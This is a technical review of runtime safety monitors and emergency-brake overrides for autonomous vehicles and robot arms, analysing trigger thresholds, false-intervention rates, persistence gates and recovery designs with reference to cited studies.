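This way, one threshold can work on different roads. When only 4 m/s² of deceleration is available and the monitor uses that value, a threshold of 0.8 fires at 38 metres and the car stops in time. If the monitor uses 7.5 m/s² instead, it fires at 24 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h, as in the table.

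A car's braking performance is hard to predict. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list wet or overheated brakes, worn tyres, ice and downhill slopes among the things that reduce braking. Curves also reduce it, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn. The average condition of the road is not enough to predict braking, since one car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind it has its tyres on ice.

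### The safe distance in RSS

RSS asks whether the car could still stop if the vehicle in front suddenly braked hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum safe distance as:

*d*_min = *v*_r *ρ* + ½ *a*_acc *ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρ a*_acc)² / 2*b*_r − *v*_f² / 2*b*_f

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a*_acc during that time and then brakes at only *b*_r, while the front car brakes at *b*_f from the start. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

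This condition applies to the car behind the lorry. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the lorry, the minimum distance at 80 km/h is 28 metres. A gap of 10 metres is therefore too short even before the lorry brakes. Under RSS, the car must brake at *b*_r or harder, after the response time, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*_f.

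The result depends heavily on the assumed braking limits. If the lorry could stop instantly, the distance would rise from 28 metres to 58. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high *b*_f covers more real situations but leads to very defensive driving, and want regulators to set the values. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance for two cars at 90 km/h under many combinations of braking ability. It ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor grip, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges, each with its own safe distance, and switching between them as conditions change.

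They also found that the formula can give a following distance that is too short to prevent a collision. It compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either has stopped. For example, suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry travelling at 54 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula requires 14 metres, but the car needs almost 19 to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for such cases.

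Triggering an emergency brake on the RSS distance would also cause many false interventions. A car that merges closely in front violates the distance immediately, even if it is pulling away, and the brake would be applied hard each time. The condition is therefore better suited to limiting how closely the policy follows other cars than to triggering a full stop.

### Causes of false triggers

All four quantities depend on the monitor's estimates of where obstacles are and where the car is going. A common error is the ghost object, a detection where no object exists. Radar is prone to ghosts because many surfaces reflect its 4-millimetre waves like a mirror. The signal may bounce off a wall on its way to or from a pedestrian, so the sensor registers a second pedestrian in the wrong place. For *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2024) recorded pedestrians and cyclists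 near walls, parked cars, a kerb and a guard rail, and labelled about 100,000 radar points as ghosts and 600,000 as real objects. The proportion of ghosts will be lower on most roads, because they chose locations that produce reflections.

The monitor's independent sensors add errors that the policy does not make, because a ghost that only the monitor detects can still stop the car. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested this in simulation with several ways of combining two driving channels. When only the second channel detected a ghost, the designs with a fixed intervention braked severely and lost availability, while a car with only the first channel was unaffected.

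Real objects can cause false triggers if the monitor puts them in the wrong place. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' tests, most false braking came from cars parked at the kerb. Their detector draws a rectangle around each car in the camera image. When the camera sees a parked car at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners extend beyond the car's wheels and appear to intrude into the driving path. The team therefore used only the central 40% of the rectangle's lower edge and narrowed the monitored corridor from 1.6 to 1.3 metres on each side of the path. However, a narrower corridor can miss obstacles to the side. In the first set of runs with the final settings, 6 of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the corridor too late or never.

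The predicted path can also be wrong. On a bend, a monitor that assumes a straight path may detect a guard rail or a parked car that the vehicle will never reach. Using the policy's planned path helps only as far as the plan extends. Hiratsuka and colleagues' policy plans 2.5 seconds ahead, or 35 metres at 50 km/h, and the monitor extends that path in a straight line. A threshold of 3 m/s² triggers the brake at 40 metres, beyond the end of the plan, so on a bend the monitor may be responding to obstacles on a stretch of road that is not part of the plan.

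The hardest false interventions to avoid are those for people who would have stopped, because the monitor may have measured everything correctly. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 m/s and would reach the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h just as the car arrives. The pedestrian is still 4 metres from the path when the 3 m/s² trigger fires, and 2.4 metres from it when the 6 m/s² trigger fires. A pedestrian can stop within a step, so even the later trigger will brake for some people who were about to wait at the kerb. Better sensors do not remove these false interventions, but better prediction of what people will do could reduce them.

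### Lidar errors in simulation

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measures how perception errors affect a simple emergency brake that fires when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. An attacker can cause lidar errors by placing specially designed objects near the road. The team simulated only the resulting errors, by adding false obstacles, removing real ones, changing distances and making detections flicker.

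False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs on a simulated highway. Nearly three quarters of these obstacles lasted less than 0.3 seconds. No collision followed, but the braking exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29% of the false stops, and the time gap between vehicles dropped below 1.2 seconds in 39% of the affected runs, which raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

Obstacles missing from the lidar data were more dangerous. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of highway runs. The brake treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and restarted its assessment, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

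Smaller errors also affected braking. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking on the highway by an average of half a second. Underestimating them made emergency braking 46% more frequent and reduced the average speed in stop-and-go traffic by 8%. When detections flickered, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52% of runs.

The team then required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the brake could fire. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, which is consistent with most false obstacles being short-lived. *LSRE* (2025) reports a similar benefit from smoothing the alarms of a network that detects risky traffic situations. During 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, smoothing the alarms over time reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. The test contained no hazards, so it could not measure how much the filter would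 delay an alarm in an emergency.

If the sensor delivers ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. Designers should add this delay to the reaction time in the trigger formula. Losing track of an object can cause a longer delay. Hiratsuka and colleagues' monitor discards an object's history after a missed detection and needs six new measurements to estimate the closing speed again. That takes at least half a second, or 7 metres of travel at the same speed.

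A rule that requires several frames therefore doesn't help with missed obstacles and can make the problem worse. Ganiuly and colleagues handled missed obstacles separately by slowing the car whenever its detections became unstable. Highway collisions fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, and average travel time rose by 6.8%.

The study is useful for showing how a brake fails, but its percentages do not predict how often such failures happen on the road, because Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors deliberately. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The team reports emergency braking in 6.1% of the 720 runs without errors, yet the lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds, which should not have triggered a brake set to 1.2 seconds. They ran each scenario 120 times without errors, but neither 41.8% nor 27.3% corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 120.

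### The corridor-monitoring brake

The lidar-based brake by Pan and colleagues addresses several of these problems. It is a last resort for speeds up to 30 km/h, with its own lidar low on the front of the car and its own small computer. The main driving system sends the planned path to the monitor, which can command the brakes.

The monitor first computes which part of the road the car's body will cover. It moves the car's four corners along the planned path and records their outermost positions, which gives a corridor that widens correctly in bends. It cuts the corridor off at the braking distance, discards all lidar points outside it, and groups the remaining points into objects.

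Pan and colleagues tested this corridor in a simulator by placing a cylinder at its outer edge, on a straight road and on bends with radii from 6 to 26 metres. The monitor detected the cylinder and stopped the car in time in every trial. A simpler four-sided zone also detected the cylinder every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials. A strip based only on the rear corners of the car failed to detect it in 57.7% of trials.

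Three checks then decide whether to brake for an object in the corridor:

- **Position.** The monitor brakes if an object occupies the corridor within the stopping distance for two consecutive scans, or immediately if the object is both wide and close. This check needs no speed estimate, so it works for objects that have just appeared. It switches off once the monitor has tracked the object reliably.
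- **Urgency.** The monitor estimates whether the object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives. If so, it brakes when the brake threat number reaches 1 or when almost no time remains before braking would be too late. The condition must hold for three consecutive scans.
- **Combined score.** If neither check fires, the monitor gives position and urgency a score from 0 to 1 each and combines them as 1 − (1 − position)(1 − urgency). It brakes if the result is at least 0.89 for two consecutive scans. Two scores of 0.7 give 0.91 and trigger the brake, while two scores of 0.6 give 0.84 and do not.

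The team ran 200,000 simulated trials in which a vehicle ahead brakes and 200,000 in which a small, pedestrian-sized object crosses the path. They scanned ten times a second and added random noise to the measurements.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Object crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions with a brake command | 140,217 (99.95%) | 26,276 (75.8%) |
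| Harmless trials | 18 | 71,497 |
| Harmless trials with a brake command | 4 | 799 (1.1%) |

The 75 misses behind a braking vehicle were slow approaches to a car that had already stopped. Neither the remaining time nor the brake threat number became critical before contact. A trigger without a sufficient stopping margin has this weakness at low speed.

The monitor missed far more of the crossing objects, 8,387 in total. The position check switches off after three scans, and the other checks need several urgent scans in a row, but an object only 0.4 metres wide does not become urgent until the car is very close. Pan and colleagues accept these misses to keep false interventions rare, and they expect the main system to handle any pedestrian who stays visible for longer. That expectation is least justified when the main system is a learned policy that has failed to detect the pedestrian.

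The 75.8% counts every avoidable collision in which the monitor commanded braking, even if the command came too late to prevent it. When the monitor reacted to a crossing object, it commanded braking on average only 0.35 seconds before impact. Because the brake has a 0.2-second delay, many of these commands probably reduced the impact speed without preventing the collision. Coverage in the crossing test is therefore likely to be below 75.8%.

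Only the crossing test gives a usable rate of false interventions, and its simulated encounters left out most of the causes of false triggers on real roads. Each trial contained a single real object, with no ghost objects or parked cars, and every crossing object kept a constant speed, so none stopped at the kerb. The 1.1% rate is per harmless encounter with a crossing object, so converting it to real traffic also requires the number of such encounters per hour.

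## From a false-positive rate to unnecessary stops per hour

Passengers notice how often a car stops unnecessarily, but most tests report a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases in which the monitor intervenes. Converting that rate into unnecessary stops per hour requires knowing what the test counted as a case and how many harmless cases occur in an hour of driving. An hour contains so many that even a low rate can mean frequent unnecessary braking.

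### Alert frames and braking events

Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on 0.6% of harmless frames. Nearly all driving is harmless, so it raises false alarms on about 0.006 × 10 × 3,600 = 216 frames an hour. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that reads a driving policy's internal signals to predict failures such as collisions and red-light violations, and compares monitors at a false-positive rate of 5% per frame. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so that rate produces false alarms on about 3,600 frames an hour.

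Alert frames are not the same as stops, because consecutive frames form one braking event. The 216 frames could be a single stop of 21.6 seconds or 216 brief jabs at the brakes. The conversion therefore needs the average length of an event:

Stops per hour = 3,600 × frames per second × false-positive rate per frame / alert frames per event

Hiratsuka and colleagues ran their emergency brake on recordings of the policy driving without it, and counted both runs and frames. Any braking in the 62 incident-free runs was a false positive.

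| Setting | Front collisions with braking at least 1 s before impact (of 41) | Incident-free runs with false braking (of 62) | False alert frames | Frames per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 36 | 38 | 769 | 20 |
| Chosen for the car | 29 | 19 | 164 | 8.6 |
| Strictest | 24 | 15 | 92 | 6.1 |

The strictest setting produced 88% fewer false alert frames than the loosest, but only 61% fewer affected runs. Counting only frames would therefore overestimate the benefit to passengers.

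At 8.6 frames per event, the 216 alert frames come to about 25 stops an hour. The true number could be higher, since an affected run may contain several short events. It could also be lower, because the recorded car kept moving past whatever triggered the alarm. A car that brakes stays in front of a wrongly placed obstacle, which can turn a short alarm into a long one.

A monitor's detection rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per failure. On the DriveTransformer policy, Liang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm on 30% of the frames in the two seconds before a failure, but raised at least one alarm before 49.7% of failures. A simpler monitor, which looks for sudden changes in the policy's plans, raised an alarm on only 14.5% of those frames but before 50.5% of failures.

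Neither event figure is impressive on its own. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames, each independently, would raise at least one in the two seconds (40 frames) before 87% of failures (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Real monitors score lower because their alarms cluster. Catching half of all failures is therefore weak evidence of a good monitor unless false alarms are also counted as events.

### Results in different units

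Other recent tests use other units. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts how many times per simulated run the car begins to brake hard unnecessarily. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a real van's recordings of scenes where a vehicle hides a pedestrian dummy with control recordings without the dummy. Further training raised the AutoVLA policy's collision-free rate from 0.559 to 0.740, but its unnecessary braking rate in the control recordings rose to 0.128. There were only three control recordings, so 0.128 cannot be the share of recordings with unnecessary braking.

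A braking rate also doesn't determine how much progress the car loses. In the same study, two versions of another policy both had an unnecessary braking rate of 1.000, but one scored 0.249 for progress and the other 0.321.

In its crossing test, Pan and colleagues' lidar brake intervened falsely in 1.12% of harmless encounters. At that rate, ten such encounters an hour would give one false intervention about every nine hours, and a hundred would give 1.1 an hour. In these examples, a rate of 0.6% per frame produces more than twenty times as many stops as 1.12% per encounter, even though the percentage is lower.

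### Precision and the share of real hazards

Precision, the share of interventions that were justified, depends on how common real hazards are. Let *h* be the share of encounters that are real hazards, *r* the monitor's recall, and *f* its false-positive rate per harmless encounter. Out of *N* encounters, *hN* are hazards and the monitor intervenes in *rhN* of them. The other (1 − *h*)*N* are harmless, and it intervenes in *f*(1 − *h*)*N* of those. This gives:

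Precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

False interventions per justified one = *f*(1 − *h*) / *rh*

In the crossing test, a recall of 75.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.12% gave a precision of 97%. Precision was this high partly because real hazards made up almost a third of the trials, excluding unavoidable collisions. The table keeps the recall and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the hazard share. Its last column gives the false-positive rate needed at each share for 100 justified interventions per false one.

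| Share of encounters that are real hazards | Precision | False interventions per justified one | False-positive rate needed for 100 justified per false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the test) | 97% | 0.03 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 1.5 | 8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 15 | 8 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 1,470 | 8 in 100 million |

If one encounter in 100,000 is a real hazard, the same brake makes about 1,470 false interventions for each justified one. To reach 100 justified interventions per false one, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of almost 150,000, to about 8 in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below that level would take about 40 million independent harmless encounters with no false interventions.

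The hazard share of one in 100,000 is an illustration. The real share depends on the roads, what counts as an encounter, and the policy, since an encounter is a hazard only if the policy would have crashed without the brake. Improving the policy therefore lowers the brake's precision. If retraining halves the policy's collisions and the brake stays the same, the number of false interventions per justified one doubles.

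The figure of 1,470 is also probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless trials were harder than most everyday encounters. In each trial, an object crossed the car's path and reached the middle of it within three seconds of when the car would arrive. A pedestrian walking along the pavement is much less likely to trigger the brake. If the false-positive rate were ten times lower in ordinary encounters, there would be about 147 false interventions per justified one.

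A monitor tested on two datasets shows the same effect. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a driving policy's planned path leads to a collision. They set the threshold to catch half of the collisions for a policy called UniAD. Precision was 95% in a simulator, where 50.4% of the samples were collisions, but 63% on real recordings, where only 8.1% of the samples were collisions.

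Applied to the simulator result, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it predicts a precision of 62% on the recordings, so the difference in hazard share could explain nearly all of the drop. The close match may be partly luck, since the measured precision of 63% has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 88%. Even a hazard share of 8.1% is far above the share of real collisions on the road, because the label counted any plan that came within a metre of another road user.

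### Persistence gates

A persistence gate lets the monitor brake only after several frames in a row have raised an alarm. It works very well if errors in different frames are independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.6% per frame, two false alarms in a row would occur about 0.006² × 36,000 = 1.3 times an hour, and three in a row about once every 130 hours.

However, real errors often persist. A parked car that the monitor wrongly places in the driving path will usually still be there in the next frame. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the average event lasts ten frames. At the same per-frame false-positive rate, the 216 alert frames an hour then form about 22 events. Of these, 81% reach a third frame, so a three-frame gate still lets through 17 or 18 stops an hour.

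Pan and colleagues simulated measurement noise as independent random errors, which their two- and three-scan gates remove best. Persistent errors would pass through more often, so the false-positive rate on the road could be higher than 1.12%. In Ganiuly and colleagues' lidar tests, a three-frame rule cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, a result between those expected for fully independent and fully persistent errors. If the errors had been independent and affected fewer than 10% of frames, the rule would have cut false braking by at least 99%.

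Because frames from the same scene are correlated, a thousand frames from one drive past a parked car provide much less evidence than a thousand separate encounters. Xiong and colleagues account for this by resampling whole scenes instead of single frames when they calculate confidence intervals.

A gate also delays justified braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres further during two extra frames. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of the obstacle while braking at 7.5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 23 km/h.

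The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses a real obstacle. If it detects the obstacle in 80% of frames, independently, the first detection takes 1.25 frames on average, but three in a row take 4.8. The gate then adds about 0.35 seconds, or 4.9 metres at 50 km/h. Allowing one missed frame, for example by braking after three alarms in four frames, reduces this delay but lets more false alarms through.

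### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

A low false-positive rate per frame can still make a false alarm likely over a whole trip. If errors are independent and occur in 0.6% of frames, a run of 400 frames has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. A team could instead choose a threshold that raises an alarm in only, say, 5% of harmless runs, but the rate may be higher on new data.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of monitors for simulated robot arms to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, one monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% and another in 26.5%. Liang and colleagues also kept their thresholds fixed on new routes and measured false-alarm rates between 2.66% and 6.36% per frame, depending on the policy and the routes.

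Anytime-valid monitoring limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm during a run, however often the monitor checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state of a machine a risk score. The score is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. While the machine behaves as assumed, the expected score never increases from one step to the next.

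The monitor tests that last condition by betting against it. It starts with an evidence value *M* of 1 and updates it at every step:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λδ*)

Here *δ* is the change in the risk score and *λ* is the stake, which the monitor must set before it measures *δ*. If the condition holds, *M* is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. For a limit of 5%, the alarm sounds when *M* reaches 20. With the simplest stake, *M* is the current risk score divided by the starting score, so the alarm sounds when the score has grown twentyfold. The team's own version raises the stake when the score has recently been rising.

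Cao and colleagues tested the 5% limit on simulated systems with valid certificates. They did 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With the adaptive stake, no starting state produced alarms in more than 0.9% of its runs.

They then tested the method on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant force on the hand, and when the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its joints. This reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its safe workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180 faulty runs. In some of the 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to trigger the alarm. Like a persistence gate, the method detects faults later in order to avoid false alarms. To get earlier alarms, the team had lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit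 on the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27%.

The stop also ended the task. The arm completed 12 of the 180 tasks without the stop and 10 with it, a loss of one in six of the tasks the faulty policy could still do. The loss looks small mainly because that policy completed so few tasks. There were no alarms in runs without a fault.

An alarm that is correct in this statistical sense can still cause an unnecessary stop. The guarantee covers alarms raised while the certificate's condition holds, but the condition can fail without leading to an accident. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47% of runs triggered an alarm, although none left the safe region. On the robot arm, 137 of the faulty runs triggered an alarm, but only 83 would have left the workspace, so at least 54 alarms stopped an arm that would have stayed inside.

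*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for a model that allows ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. The guarantee holds only while the real process stays within those ranges. For a car, the model would have to include the full variety of normal traffic, or ordinary behaviour could trigger the alarm.

Cao and colleagues' method limits the probability of a false alarm in each run separately, because the monitor resets *M* at the start of every run. With a limit of 5% per trip and three trips an hour, the expected number of false alarms could be as high as 0.15 an hour, or about one every seven hours. Keeping the probability of any false alarm below 5% over 1,000 trips would require a limit of 0.005% per trip. The alarm would then sound when *M* reaches 20,000 instead of 20. If *M* grows by the same factor at each step, that takes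 about 3.3 times as long.

### From stops to lost time

How much time false interventions cost depends on how quickly the car recovers. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* brakes to a standstill at *b*, waits for *w* seconds, and accelerates back to its old speed at *a*. Compared with driving on, it loses:

*R* = *w* + (*v*/2)(1/*b* + 1/*a*)

At 50 km/h, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and acceleration at 1.5 m/s², the second term is 5.6 seconds. Even an immediate release therefore costs 5.6 seconds if the car has already stopped. If the car makes *n* false stops per hour of normal driving, the share of total trip time it loses is:

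Share lost = *nR* / (3,600 + *nR*)

When progress means time spent driving normally, this is the part of the availability cost that comes from false interventions.

| False stops per hour of normal driving | Released at once | Waits 1 minute | Waits 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.7% | 31% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 0.2% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Shortening the wait after each stop can help as much as lowering the false-positive rate. A car that stops 25 times an hour and drives on immediately loses less time than one that stops 1.1 times an hour and waits ten minutes for help. The calculation should use the average delay across all stops, including the rare long ones. If one stop in twenty needs ten minutes of help, that adds 30 seconds to the average.

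False stops can also waste more time than the monitor saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the break-even point for robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. A correct alarm saves the rest of an attempt that would have failed, while a false one adds a reset and a new attempt. For a policy that failed in 13.7% of runs, one monitor would break even with false alarms in only 1.01% of successful runs, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would lose time overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3.3%. Monitors saved time in some tests with weaker policies, which failed more often.

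Every failure in that study was a task that ran out of time, whereas a crash can put a car out of service for days. With a one-minute wait, 1,470 false stops take up about 27 hours. Even a brake with that ratio would save vehicle time overall if each justified intervention prevented a crash that would have kept the car off the road for longer than that.

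## Choosing what the override does and how driving resumes

The car's response to an alarm affects both the harm done by a false alarm and the benefit of a justified one. Full braking to a standstill is the simplest response to build and check. Designers can also make the car brake more gently, release the throttle, request a new path from the policy, hand control to a second planner, or steer around the obstacle.

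### Braking less, or for less time

The table compares four responses for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The second column gives the car's stopping distance if the obstacle is real. The other columns show the effects of a one-second false alarm, assuming that the car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and that the driver behind does not react while the car slows down.

| Response | Distance needed to stop | Speed lost | Time lost | Gap lost to the car behind |
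|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the throttle (1 m/s²) | 96 m | 4 km/h | 0.06 s | 0.5 m |
| Brake gently (3 m/s²) | 32 m | 11 km/h | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
| Brake fully (7.5 m/s²) until the alarm ends | 13 m | 27 km/h | 1.6 s | 4 m |
| Brake fully to a standstill | 13 m | 50 km/h | 5.6 s | 13 m |

The last two responses brake equally hard, but continuing to a standstill loses more than three times as much time. It also uses up nearly all of the gap to a driver following one second behind.

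Releasing the throttle barely disrupts driving but prevents few collisions by itself. A coasting car still hits an obstacle 40 metres ahead at 38 km/h. Coasting makes more sense for a threat that may never materialise, such as an obstacle in the next lane. After two seconds of coasting, the car can stop in 9 metres instead of 13.

Gentle braking prevents a collision only if the alarm comes early, and it leaves little margin if the monitor's estimate of the closing speed is too low. A graded response avoids these problems by starting gently and braking harder as the danger grows.

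Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested such responses for adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead at a set distance. They left the driving policies, most of which were learned, unchanged and put a filter between each policy and the simulated car. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies a safety constraint. The minimum gap is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, or about 24 metres at 50 km/h.

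The most successful filter lets the car lose at most a fifth of its gap above the required minimum every tenth of a second. It rarely intervenes when the car has 10 metres to spare, because the gap may then shrink by 2 metres in that time, but it makes the car brake at 1 metre to spare, where the limit is 20 centimetres. The filter checks this limit against eight models of the car, which differ in mass, road slope and response to commands. The policies alone collided in 904 of 2,400 simulated runs. With this filter, none collided, and the gap stayed above the minimum in 2,375 runs. The filter received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so these results do not account for sensor errors.

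When the filter finds no acceptable command, it brakes as hard as it can, but Zhou and colleagues note that even this may not satisfy the constraint. In an analysis of another of their filters, the filter used this fallback in 1,224 of 90,000 steps, and the gap fell below the minimum in 31 of 180 runs, though without a collision. The simulated car could brake at only about 4 m/s², or little more than 3 with extra load or weakened brakes, while the vehicle ahead braked at 4. No stronger command was available by then, so the remedy is to start braking earlier.

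Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compared an emergency brake that reacts to time to collision with a graded response called a shield. The shield is a precomputed table of the throttle and brake levels permitted in each situation. It permits a level if the probability of avoiding a collision after choosing that level is at least a fixed fraction of the highest achievable probability. For example, if the best level avoids a collision with probability 0.99 and the fraction is 0.9, the shield permits every level with a probability of at least about 0.89.

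The tests took place in a simulated car park with 20 arrangements of moving pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds. When both systems were triggered, the emergency brake had priority.

| Average over the tests | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the emergency brake was active | 19% | 8% | not fitted |
| Brake pedal position (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
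| Jerk (change in acceleration per second) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to the nearest pedestrian | 4.2 m | 4.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Distance to the destination | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride and made slightly more progress. However, results varied widely between arrangements, with standard deviations for jerk of 0.80 with the emergency brake and 0.65 with the shield. Cano Córdoba gives no collision counts, so the comparison is evidence about comfort and progress but not coverage. The car with both systems used the brake most and made the least progress, which suggests a team should tune two overrides together.

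### Requesting a new path

Braking is unnecessary if the policy can find a safe way past the obstacle once it knows the obstacle is there. In Synergistic Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor sends the obstacles' locations with its request for a new plan. It then checks the new action and brakes only if that also fails the check.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this exchange does not weaken the monitor's guarantee, because the car can execute only a verified action or the fallback. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the fallback always works from the car's current state. The second assumption failed in the cruise-control tests.

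The request also takes time, so the monitor has to send it well before the last moment for braking.

The team tested the exchange in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving, with a planner that accepts such constraints. They made the planner miss an obstacle in its lane, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car came close enough to trigger the brake. The result shows that replanning can replace a stop, but the team reports no nuPlan runs without the message, so it is unclear how many of the 29 completions depended on it.

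The monitor also uses the policy's lane estimate. To measure the benefit in CARLA, the team placed an undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. The older design, Perception Simplex, completed 1 of 10 runs. The new one completed 7 of 10, usually by releasing the throttle instead of braking. Neither design hit the obstacle. The milder response still delayed the car, and the completed runs took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the policy alone.

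When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run with the policy alone and stopped in every run with either monitored design. None of these runs reached the end of the route, because the test ended when the car stopped. The team had replaced the policy's commands with ones recorded on an empty road, so the policy could not have reacted to the obstacle.

Using the lane estimate creates a new way for the monitor to fail. If the policy misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the monitor may assign the obstacle to the neighbouring lane and merely release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both estimates are wrong. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure by itself, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. The probability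 of failure is then:

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a monitor
- *f*₁ with the older monitor
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new one

With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, these probabilities are 82%, 10% and 46%. The team describes the added risk as marginal and excludes double errors from its guarantee. How much double errors matter depends on how often the two errors occur together. Both estimates come from the same network and the same sensor data, so fog or a dirty lens could plausibly affect both.

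### Handing control to a second planner

A second planner can keep the car moving when the policy cannot produce a safe path. *The Safety Shell* describes a car with two or three complete driving channels, each with its own perception and planning. Every tenth of a second, an arbiter checks each channel's path against every channel's perception of the surroundings. For each path, it calculates how much time remains before emergency braking would come too late.

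In the tests, the arbiter braked only when the active channel had 0.4 seconds or less left and no other channel was safe. The second channel could take over earlier, once the main channel had 1.5 seconds or less left. In one test, the main channel estimated that a pedestrian was farther from the road than they really were. With 1.6 seconds left, the arbiter kept the main channel in control to give it time to correct the error. One step later, 1.5 seconds remained, so the second channel took over and the car continued without an emergency stop.

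The study compared how this design and three others performed when the second perception system reported a pedestrian who was not there. The table shows the share of runs in which the car reached its destination in reasonable time, and the average peak braking.

| Design | Ghost in the lane | Ghost during a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor with an emergency brake | 0%, 8 m/s² | 0%, 8 m/s² |
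| RSS limits with two extra perception systems | 0%, 8 m/s² | 89%, 8 m/s² |
| One planner avoiding every object that either perception system detects | 100%, 0.6 m/s² | 100%, 3.5 m/s² |
| Safety Shell with two channels | 100%, 0.2 m/s² | 100%, 3.6 m/s² |

In the last two designs, the planner could find a way around the ghost, so the false alarm did not end the trip. The ghost had little to do with the braking during the left turn, because the main channel alone braked about as hard to make the turn. The simple monitor scored 0% partly because it never returns control after an intervention.

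The planner that avoided every object either system detected had only the emergency brake to fall back on, so it could not continue when it produced a dangerous path. The Safety Shell continued in those tests by switching channels.

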